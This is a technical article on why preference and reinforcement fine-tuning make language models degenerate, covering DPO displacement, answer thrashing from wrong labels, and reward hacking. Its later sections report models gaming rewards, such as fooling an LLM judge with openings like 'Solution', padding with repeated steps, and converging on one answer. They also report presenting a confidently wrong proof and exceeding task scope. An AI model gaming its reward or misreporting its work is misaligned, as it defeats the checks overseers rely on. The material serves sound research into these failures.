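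For longer answers, they measured how similar the chosen and rejected answers were in the model's internal representations. They ranked the pairs in a dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups where the two answers were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses, so shared wording alone is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement.

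In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and rejected answers were refusals, so the training contrasted two similar answers and shifted probability to compliance. Counting loops in the output would not detect this serious failure. Their theory also shows that displacement gets worse if the chosen answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another, but displacement can happen without such contradictions.

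Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a sequence of three effects. The rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training then does little except suppress rejected answers, and probability disperses to answers that the data never contained. Their argument starts from the slope of the loss with respect to each answer's probability:

$$\frac{\partial L / \partial p(y^-)}{\partial L / \partial p(y^+)} = -\frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)}$$

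If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to probability is 100 times as steep for the rejected answer. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal weight. Some imbalance remains, because raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9.

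Yan and colleagues showed the sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, all labelled correctly. The chosen answers first gained probability, then lost it to two answers that appeared in none of the pairs. But the network trained on the same few pairs for 500 passes, while language models usually see each pair only a few times.

These accounts predict different text. Squeezing should favour whatever the model was already most likely to write, which may be a loop. Displacement can produce a fluent answer with the wrong meaning, and dispersion could produce almost anything. The main experiments behind these accounts measured probabilities, refusals and correct answers. They show that DPO can shift probability to unintended outputs, but not how often the result is a loop.

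Later work has supported the squeezing effect and refined its cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, where the push against rejected answers grows fastest. In models that process both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO reduces its push on pairs containing them, but often not by enough. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) cautions that pushing down rejected answers may be partly why DPO generalises better than SFT, so removing that push altogether could do harm.

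### Quality can peak early

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO suffers from overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each of three losses. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rate rose, peaked and fell. A curve that earlier researchers had used for RLHF fitted the results well:

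$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models with the weakest limits on KL divergence did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so overtraining can happen before a model has seen the whole dataset once. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO.

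Within each model size, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs tracked the win rate, so these usual training statistics didn't reveal its peak. A falling chosen-answer likelihood isn't a reliable warning either. The reference model has usually been through SFT on the chosen answers, so the average log-probability of those answers is expected to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. In these experiments, the win rate at first improved while that likelihood fell, and the win rate declined only later.

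But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that such falls rarely reverse. In its experiments, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass lost more in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% with the paper's own loss function, which pulls harder towards the reference model when a chosen answer loses probability.

A lower win rate may only mean worse summaries. *Antislop* (2025) comes closer to showing that overtraining can break a model. It trains Gemma-3-12B to avoid overused phrases, using pairs of single tokens that could follow the same text. With DPO, the model reached only 40% accuracy on these preferences before it degraded substantially. With FTPO, the paper's own method, which stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens once it reaches a set size, the model reached nearly 100% with minimal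 degradation. A gap that keeps growing can explain the damage from DPO, but opposing pressures on shared tokens can't, because no tokens follow the ones that differ.

### Entropy and probability mass as early signs

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for warning signs in the token probabilities. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters for one pass on 62,600 public preference pairs and on a larger private dataset. They then used a reward model to compare these models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models.

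With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely tokens rose at first as the tokens of the chosen answers lost some of their lead, which made the output more varied and usually better. Entropy later fell as the model came to favour a few tokens, which by then were often not the ones in the chosen answers. Quality often peaked when entropy began to fall. The squeezing effect would predict this late fall in entropy.

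With a hinge loss, a variant of SLiC, the entropy kept rising and the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell instead. This makes the model more likely to pick an unlikely token, which Shi and colleagues warn can lead to sudden changes of language. In a 200-token answer, unrestricted sampling picks a token outside the top ten about four times if those ten hold 98% of the probability, and about ten times if they hold 95%.

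The decoding method can hide this second sign. Shi and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.75, which never picks a token outside the top ten as long as those ten hold at least 75% of the probability. The model could therefore deteriorate for some time before its text got worse.

The number of distinct n-grams across different answers kept rising after quality peaked, even as the models began to produce less relevant or nonsensical tokens. Someone who monitored only repetition would have seen an improvement. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when the entropy falls below a threshold, but they don't specify its value, and some tasks need a wider spread of tokens than others.

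### Longer answers and cut-offs

DPO models often write longer answers as training continues. People who compare answers tend to favour longer ones, and Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO answers kept growing after quality had stopped improving. They also found that an answer's length best predicted the reward implied by the trained model in smaller models and under tight limits on KL divergence, perhaps because a model with little capacity to change learns simple features first. Adding a length penalty did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

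The share of answers cut off at the token limit can increase much faster than the average length. Suppose the end token has the same probability at every step and the limit is 2,048 tokens. If answers average 280 tokens, about 0.07% reach the limit. If the average doubles to 560, about 2.6% do, nearly 40 times as many.

A developer can track two rates to tell whether answers are cut off because they are wordy or because they loop. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) tracks both in on-policy distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. The truncation rate is the same as the clipped ratio, and the repetition rate is the share of answers that file compression shows to be highly repetitive. In a DPO run, a rise in truncation alone would suggest longer answers, while a rise in both would suggest loops.

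Longer answers are also poor evidence of likelihood displacement. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the chosen answers' likelihood and the length of the models' outputs, at either model size. The two problems may even come from different pairs. A model learns to write more from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, but Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often the longer one in the pairs most likely to cause displacement.

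### What the remedies do to the text

Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer, as the Llama 3 team did, trains the model to imitate that answer as well as to widen the gap between it and the rejected one. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, this term prevented the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusals further. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with such a term avoid collapse on mathematics but do poorly on chat benchmarks. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Models that kept a higher likelihood for the chosen answer recalled facts better but wrote less varied answers, and too high a likelihood reduced the win rate.

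A larger $\beta$ keeps the text closer to what the model wrote before DPO, including any faults. In *Antislop*, raising $\beta$ to 1.0 reduced the degradation but made the model 15.9% less effective at avoiding the unwanted phrases.

Fresh on-policy pairs, which the model in training writes, reduce the squeezing effect because the rejected answers are less unlikely. Yan and colleagues compared four kinds of pairs for training two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. The table shows the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

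| Training pairs | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model wrote both answers | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Model wrote only the rejected answer | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model wrote only the chosen answer | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Model wrote neither | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs written entirely by the model worked best at both sizes. In the smaller model, off-policy rejected answers made the results worse than no DPO, but the larger model gained from pairs it hadn't written. These scores don't show whether the failed solutions were broken or simply wrong.

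When new pairs are too expensive, Ren and Sutherland suggest running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough to weaken the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a conventionally trained one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why on-policy DPO often outperforms off-policy DPO.

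However, on-policy pairs can make displacement worse. In the refusal experiment, the model wrote both answers in each pair, and most pairs were two refusals. Sampling both answers from one model avoids very unlikely rejected answers, but it tends to produce answers that are similar to each other, so developers also need to select pairs whose answers differ enough.

Early stopping preserves the quality the text had before the decline, but preference pairs don't all reach their best point at the same time. Fisch and colleagues point out that pairs of similar answers may already be heading towards a degenerate solution while the model still has more to learn from pairs with clearer differences.

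These remedies limit collateral damage but don't target loops. Kutalev and Markoff did target loops, by using looping text as the rejected answers. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) took the same approach, using rejected answers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions, and DPO reduced all three kinds of repetition it studied.

### Telling overtraining from a shared-token conflict

Timing is the first clue to whether conflicting signals or overtraining caused the damage. DPO's training signal is strongest at the start, so a conflict over shared tokens should begin to change the end token's probability in the first steps. Damage from overtraining should appear only after quality has peaked. That peak may come a quarter of the way through the first pass, so a developer needs several checkpoints from before then. The developer should plot looping and quality against KL divergence as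 well as the number of steps.

Measuring each kind of token separately is more informative than tracking the chosen answer's total likelihood, which can fall with a shared-token conflict, with overtraining, and in healthy runs. In the therapy dialogues, Lai and colleagues found that DPO and their own method, TD-DPO, changed the tokens that differed between the two replies by almost the same amount, but DPO changed the shared tokens more. If loops appear while the shared tokens and the end token are losing probability, a shared-token conflict is more likely. If probability is concentrating on the top tokens everywhere, even on prompts unlike the training pairs, overtraining is more likely.

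Masking the shared tokens should reduce loops caused by a conflict, but the gap between the other tokens can still grow, so overtraining can continue. A shorter run or a larger $\beta$ should help with overtraining. Masking also removes tokens from the loss, which may slow the model's movement away from the reference. Comparing masked and unmasked runs at the same KL divergence controls for that slowdown.

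In the therapy experiment, masking worked, which suggests that the shared tokens or the end token caused the loops, but three passes over the pairs could easily have caused overtraining too. Counting loops and measuring the KL divergence at several checkpoints during the first pass would show whether overtraining contributed.

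## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards the wrong answer?

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program often compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, the label, and gives a reward if they match. It doesn't check the working. If the label is wrong, the model earns the reward only by giving that wrong answer, however good its reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the clearest published example of how rewarding a wrong answer can affect a model's text. A system card is a developer's report on a model's training and testing, published at release. A geometry problem asked for the area of a triangle, and the model's working reduced it to $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, so $S = 24$. But the label was 48, so training had given higher rewards for that answer.

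### 24 or 48

In its reasoning, the model first wrote that S was 48, then multiplied −12 by −2 and corrected this to 24. It still gave 48 as its final answer, then wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It made more corrections, some in capital letters, but kept returning to 48. It wrote that a demon had possessed it, decided to accept 48, reversed that decision, and finally wrote that it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed too. Its submitted solution correctly derives $S = 24$ but then gives the area as 48.

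Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing." The model would write 48, check it and get 24, then write 48 again when it tried to state that result.

All the switching happened in the reasoning. The submitted solution is short and complete, so a program that checked final answers for loops or early stops would have found none. The program that assigned the rewards would have marked the solution correct. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a rewarded transcript more likely, including the reasoning, so training could have reinforced the switching along with the answer.

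### Why the model could still work out 24

A model can earn the reward on a mislabelled problem by learning faulty reasoning that leads to 48, or by keeping its correct reasoning and writing 48 at the end. Faulty reasoning would require a mistake in simple algebra, and the model earns rewards on many other problems by doing the same algebra correctly. Writing 48 for this one triangle doesn't reduce its reward on those problems. This would explain why the model memorised the wrong answer but could still derive the right one.

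It also shows where the training signals contradict each other. The rewards for this problem consistently favour 48, but almost every other problem rewards the model for answering 24 when the working ends in $S = 24$.

A simple calculation suggests that thrashing needs both a strong habit and a reliable check. Suppose the model writes 48 with probability $m$ each time it states its answer, and 24 otherwise. If it writes 48, it detects the mistake with probability $c$ and tries again. It stops when it writes 24 or misses the mistake. The chance that it detects at least $k$ mistakes in a row is $(mc)^k$. The table uses invented values.

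| Chance of writing 48 ($m$) | Chance of noticing ($c$) | Ten or more mistakes noticed in a row | Final answer is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.06% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.06% | 10% |

Long thrashing is common only in the middle row. The wrong label has done the most harm in the last row, where the model gives 48 nine times out of ten, but the text there almost always looks normal. Thrashing could therefore appear partway through training and then disappear as the model stops rejecting the wrong answer. In a real transcript $m$ would probably also rise with each slip, because models tend to copy what they have already written.

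A wrong label may also have no effect on the model. If the wrong label is 48 and the model never writes 48, none of its attempts earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic used two methods to test whether the model had memorised the answer 48. The first was an attribution graph, which shows which of a model's internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can associate with a concept or tendency) contributed to an output. Anthropic traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. The second was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Its output for a token in the problem statement included the phrases "Classic geometry problem recognition" and "the standard answer is 48".

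Both results suggest that the tendency to say 48 began before the model calculated anything. An ordinary arithmetic slip would arise during the calculation, so this timing is good evidence of memorisation. The oracle's description could be a plausible guess, since a language model wrote it, but the attribution graph supports the same conclusion.

The results don't show where the model learned the answer. If the problem really is a classic, the wrong answer may have been on the web and could have ended up in both the label and the model's pretraining data. The reward would then have strengthened an existing tendency. Looking for the "say 48" feature in a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would help to settle this. A stronger test would be to repeat the training with the label corrected and see whether the thrashing disappears.

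Anthropic also found that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. The same feature was active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes, so its activity alone does not show that a label is wrong.

### A broader explanation

Two months later, in April, Anthropic revised its account in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says wrong labels don't explain every case, because thrashing also occurs on text such as variable names in code. The model tries to write one name, writes another, notices the mistake and repeats it. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, with a memorised wrong answer as one example.

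Such a sequence can also come from ordinary pretraining, even if the reward for the finished program is entirely accurate. For example, a model that has seen thousands of programs in which the variable `height` comes just after `width` might keep writing `height` in a program that needs `depth` there.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate near 0.03% for the older model. The drop could reflect cleaner labels, but Mythos Preview may instead have trained on each problem fewer times or been less prone to memorising sequences.

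Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Someone who sees only the final output might think the model stopped early, although it may have written a lot of reasoning first.

Thrashing can be a sign of a wrong label, but it doesn't prove there is one. Anthropic reports that it often saw thrashing in Opus 4.6 on mislabelled problems, without saying what share of thrashing cases involved a wrong label. The share of wrong labels that lead to thrashing is also unknown and may be small. If 1% of transcripts came from mislabelled problems, an overall thrashing rate of 0.01% would mean that at most one in a hundred of those transcripts contained thrashing. Finding wrong labels this way would therefore take a very large number of transcripts.

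Developers could measure both shares by deliberately mislabelling a random set of problems and comparing the thrashing rate on those with the rate on correctly labelled ones. They would need to do this at several points in training, because thrashing may come and go.

### When the task is impossible

Models also repeat themselves when a task can't be done, or when they can't find a way to do it. In one of the transcripts that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6, the model was trying to evaluate an integral $I$ and reached

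$$I = \frac{\pi^2}{3} - 4\left(\frac{\pi^2}{12} - \frac{I}{4}\right)$$

The right-hand side simplifies to $I$, so the equation doesn't determine the integral's value. The model wrote that this was another tautology and that every approach led back to itself. Its reasoning was circular, but it didn't alternate between two answers, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the difficulty to a wrong label.

Mythos Preview provides two more extreme examples. In one, the task was to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality. The model soon identified the problem as underspecified but attempted a proof anyway. It repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, and it continued even after writing that it would give up. It then turned to a trivial special case, setting the free variables to zero, and went over this approach 56 times. Finally, it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

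In the other, the question was simple, but answering it required a command-line tool that returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get a result. After the first dozen or so commands failed silently, it tried increasingly elaborate workarounds, such as writing the output into file names or sending it through network queries. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. It ended by drafting and redrafting an apology for being unable to answer.

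Both cases can be explained without a contradiction between training signals. The proof attempt failed because of how the problem was posed, and the tool attempts failed because of a fault in the environment. Some persistence is reasonable, since a command that fails once may work the next time, but it was a mistake for the model to continue long after the results had stopped providing new information.

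Telling these cases apart from thrashing requires reading the repetitions, not just counting them. In the triangle problem, the calculation kept giving 24 while the stated answer kept returning to 48, which points to a particular label that someone can check. In the failed proof, no valid derivation supported a competing answer, and with the silent tool, the transcript showed that the output was missing. The remedy in both cases is to repair or remove the task, and Anthropic has sometimes found such tasks by looking for signs of distress in transcripts.

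### Later models

Newer models show two further causes of similar behaviour, one of which is unrelated to training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a safeguard that changed the model's capabilities while it was running, to stop people from using it to build competing models. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures that Anthropic describes as qualitatively similar to answer thrashing. The released version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that forwards such requests to a less capable model.

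The prototypes could make the model fail this way without any new training. A developer who sees thrashing should therefore run the same prompts with all runtime modifications turned off before searching the labels.

The other cause is an ambiguous question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports rates of "sustained uncertainty", in which a model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. This never appeared in more than 4% of the sampled post-training transcripts for Opus 5, but it exceeded 10% early in post-training for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The Opus 4.8 rate is about a thousand times the rate of thrashing in Mythos Preview. The models and definitions differ, but frequent changes of mind are clearly much more common than thrashing.

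In one transcript, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It argued that 2/5 used more of the problem's setup, while 1/3 made the problem better posed. It changed its mind 30 times before settling on one. Committing to either answer probably prompted the model to look for objections, and there were good objections to both.

Anthropic doesn't use the term "answer thrashing" for the probability problem, and the reasoning looks different. There were real arguments for both answers, so either label would be defensible, whereas the calculation for the triangle supported only one answer. Ambiguous problems could still produce contradictory targets if the labels followed different readings on very similar problems, but a single ambiguous problem is enough to cause switching between answers.

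Wrong labels also seem unlikely to explain most of the frustration that models express in training. Anthropic found that expressed frustration fell during post-training in Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Memorising wrong labels would tend to increase it at first, because each reward strengthens the habit. Anthropic said it was still uncertain about the root cause in Mythos 5.

Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during post-training than other recent models did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in Anthropic's welfare assessment of the next version. Neither comment is specifically about thrashing, so they are only weak evidence about whether thrashing has become rarer since Mythos Preview.

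### Rewards that pull apart

The reward for an answer often combines several scores, and these can favour different answers. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on a question about a dangerous chemical, because the most detailed answer may also be the most harmful. The usual way of combining rewards gives little reason to expect such conflicts to make a model's text degenerate.

Developers typically use a weighted sum of the scores, so every answer still gets a single number $r$. As with a single reward, the best solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. The model therefore shifts towards whole answers with a high total. Broken text becomes common only if it has a high total or if training fails to find this solution. The next table applies this rule to four possible answers to the chemical question,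 with invented scores and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Before training | Equal weights | Harmlessness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Safe information with a warning | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20% | 72% | 73% |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 19.9% | 10% | 27% |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

With equal weights, the model usually gives the compromise answer. Doubling the weight on harmlessness makes refusals almost three times as common. The model becomes more evasive, but its text is still fluent.

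Training on harmlessness alone would not make gibberish common in this example. Gibberish gets a perfect score because nobody can misuse it, but refusals score just as well, and the reference model writes them 199 times as often. The reward doesn't favor either one, so that ratio would hold and gibberish would stay below 0.5% of outputs.

Contradictory labels also lead to fluent answers in reinforcement learning. If 70% of the labels for the bridge question give 1932 and 30% give 1934, answering 1932 earns an average reward of 0.7 and answering 1934 earns 0.3. When the reference model gives the two years equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of 1932 by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.1} \approx 55$, so the model gives that year 98% of the time. After SFT on the same labels, it would do so 70% of the time. A contradiction like this is therefore even harder to detect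 from the answers after reinforcement learning, because the model nearly always gives the majority answer.

Anthropic's tests of finished models show competing demands leading to fluent failures, but they don't show which rewards were responsible. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) asked Mythos 5.1 to assert something false, obedience conflicted with honesty. The model complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. On factual questions without access to sources, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

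Opus 5 had a similar problem with a coding test that rewards working code but penalises changes outside the task. At its highest effort settings, the model made more changes than the task required and its score fell. Anthropic notes that the extra changes could be high-quality or helpful, and that a brief instruction to stay within scope restored performance on most of the affected tasks. The model also stated answers confidently surprisingly often when it was unsure. A measure of degenerate output would miss all of these failures.

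Rewarding both accuracy and brevity is more dangerous, because the shortest possible answer is an empty one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer loses a fixed amount per 1,000 tokens. With the invented accuracies below, the best length depends on the size of that penalty.

| Answer length | Accuracy | Score, penalty 0.1 | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
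| Empty | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 200 tokens | 60% | 0.58 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 400 tokens | 80% | 0.76 | **0.60** | −0.80 |
| 800 tokens | 88% | **0.80** | 0.48 | −2.32 |

A moderate length penalty leads to a reasonable compromise, with shorter answers and somewhat lower accuracy. If the penalty is very large, an empty answer earns the highest total reward. The model produces this degenerate output because the reward consistently favours it, not because the model is switching between two goals.

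On hard problems, even a small penalty can have this effect. If a model solves a problem in only 2% of attempts and needs 1,600 tokens for each, a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens gives an average score of $0.02 - 0.16 = -0.14$. The same penalty that favours 800-token answers on ordinary problems would then train the model to stop immediately on the hardest ones. Early stops would point to this cause if they were concentrated on hard problems and became rarer when the developers lowered the penalty. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes the incentive to stop immediately, because a failed attempt then scores no worse than an empty answer.

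## Does reward hacking show up as broken text?

When a length penalty is so large that an empty answer earns the most, the reward is still working as the developers specified. A learned reward can favour broken text unintentionally. A reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and its scores are less reliable on text unlike those answers. Some scores are too high, and reinforcement learning shifts the model being fine-tuned towards high-scoring text even when the scores are wrong.

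The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains why this tends to happen late in a run. Early on, the model still writes the kind of answer that the reward model learned from, and a higher score usually means a better answer. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), reports that many reward models lose accuracy when only the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Endless repetition is a far bigger change, and preference data probably contain few examples of it because the chat models that write the answers rarely loop.

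The KL penalty is supposed to keep the model from producing such text. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers is a certain kind of gibberish, and the reward model scores it 0.1 above a good answer. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the gibberish by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. The gibberish then makes up about one in 370,000 answers with $\beta = 0.1$, about 2% with $\beta = 0.01$, and nearly all of them with $\beta = 0.001$.

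Training may never find this solution, because it can't reward text that the model never writes. A run that samples 256 answers per step has a 23% chance of producing that gibberish at least once in 1,000 steps. Broken text is a more likely exploit if the model can reach it gradually, for example if a slightly repetitive answer scores a little higher than a clean one and a more repetitive answer scores higher still.

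### Early evidence from summaries

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described such a case in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then optimized language models against it. With light optimization, people preferred the new summaries. With heavier optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimized summaries were badly written and full of odd phrases, though they still reflected the content of the posts.

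Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human comparisons at every stage of many runs was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO.

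The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the slope is zero, and returns to its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, the model has lost all its gains when the divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. This ratio is the same for any positive $a$ and $b$.

The curve shows only the gold score, which could fall because the model writes gibberish or because it writes padding or flattery in perfect English. We can't predict from the curve alone that an overoptimized model will get stuck repeating itself.

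### Step scores and endless repetition

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the result. This gives the model being trained more detailed feedback, but Liu and colleagues warn that it can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, perhaps because a shortage of labelled steps makes the scores noisy.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of repetition as an exploit in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems, with $\beta = 0.001$ and no check of the final answer. With two existing kinds of step score, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on test problems fell. The answers became extremely long, and their repetition rate, measured on pairs and triples of words, approached its maximum of 1.

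In one example, the model made a mistake while adding up an arithmetic sequence and started again. It then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" as the heading of one step after another and ended in fragments such as "Let9". In another, it began a counting problem about the residents of a town, then repeated instructions to find the maximum and minimum of a function that the problem didn't mention.

This reward contained no conflicting signals. The exploit probably arose because training added up the step scores, so extra steps could raise the total. Suppose a reward model gives every sound step 0.9 and every repeated step 0.5. The table compares the sum of these scores with the sum of their logarithms, with the highest total in each column in bold.

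| Answer | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| One opening step, then nothing | 0.9 | **−0.1** |
| Complete solution in eight steps | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| The same solution plus 100 repeated steps | **57.2** | −70.2 |

Adding the scores makes repetition the best strategy, even though the reward model rates each repeated step as mediocre. Adding their logarithms removes that incentive because every step lowers the total, but the shortest answer then scores highest. The complete solution doesn't score highest under either method. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the same two kinds of step score, the answers did become much shorter. So one flawed reward model can cause loops or early stops, depending on how the developers combine its scores.

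The calculation leaves out the baseline subtracted from the rewards during training, and it doesn't explain every result. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their own reward that scored every step positively. By the table's logic, this should have favoured long answers, but answer length collapsed too.

Their main method also adds logarithms, but it trains the step scores so that the total reflects the chance of reaching the correct final answer. An opening step with nothing after it contains no correct answer, so it should score badly. Training with this reward stayed stable. The model solved 77.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, compared with 76.2% for a model they trained on checked final answers.

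### When an opening phrase is enough

A model can also exploit a language model judge with very short answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare a model's answers with reference answers and reward those it judged correct. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently accepted.

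They then gave ten such worthless responses, including a blank space and a colon, to several judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and how closely it agreed with people on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Worthless responses accepted, average | Worst single result |
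|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 13% | 31% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 3% |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted worthless responses more than four times as often. We therefore learn little about how a judge treats broken answers by testing it on ordinary ones.

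Writing only an opening phrase increases a model's reward if the judge accepts the phrase more often than the model solves the problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the single word "Solution" on 91% of AIME problems, so a model that solves 30% of them could triple its reward by writing that word and stopping. If the judge accepted the word 1% of the time, this would increase reward only on problems the model solves less than 1% of the time.

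Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge in the table themselves. They added the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled as wrong, to its 160,000 training examples. Asking judges to reason first and taking a majority vote was less reliable, and raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 88% to 96%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut that rate to zero, but on open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

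A repetition count wouldn't detect this collapse, because "Solution" doesn't repeat anything. The average answer length would reveal it. So would the number of distinct phrases across many answers, since every problem gets much the same response.

### When agreement is the reward

Some developers train models without reference answers or a separate judge. The model answers each problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer, but the reward measures agreement, not correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

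That would make the model confidently wrong on some problems, but wouldn't in itself break the text. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a more drastic outcome when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,400 contest problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with correct labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward and the KL divergence jumped. By then, the model was writing essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

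Giving the same answer to every problem guarantees full agreement and is easier to learn than thousands of separate solutions. Once the final answer no longer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning can turn into gibberish without lowering the reward. Only the KL penalty discourages this, and it was weak here ($\beta = 0.001$).

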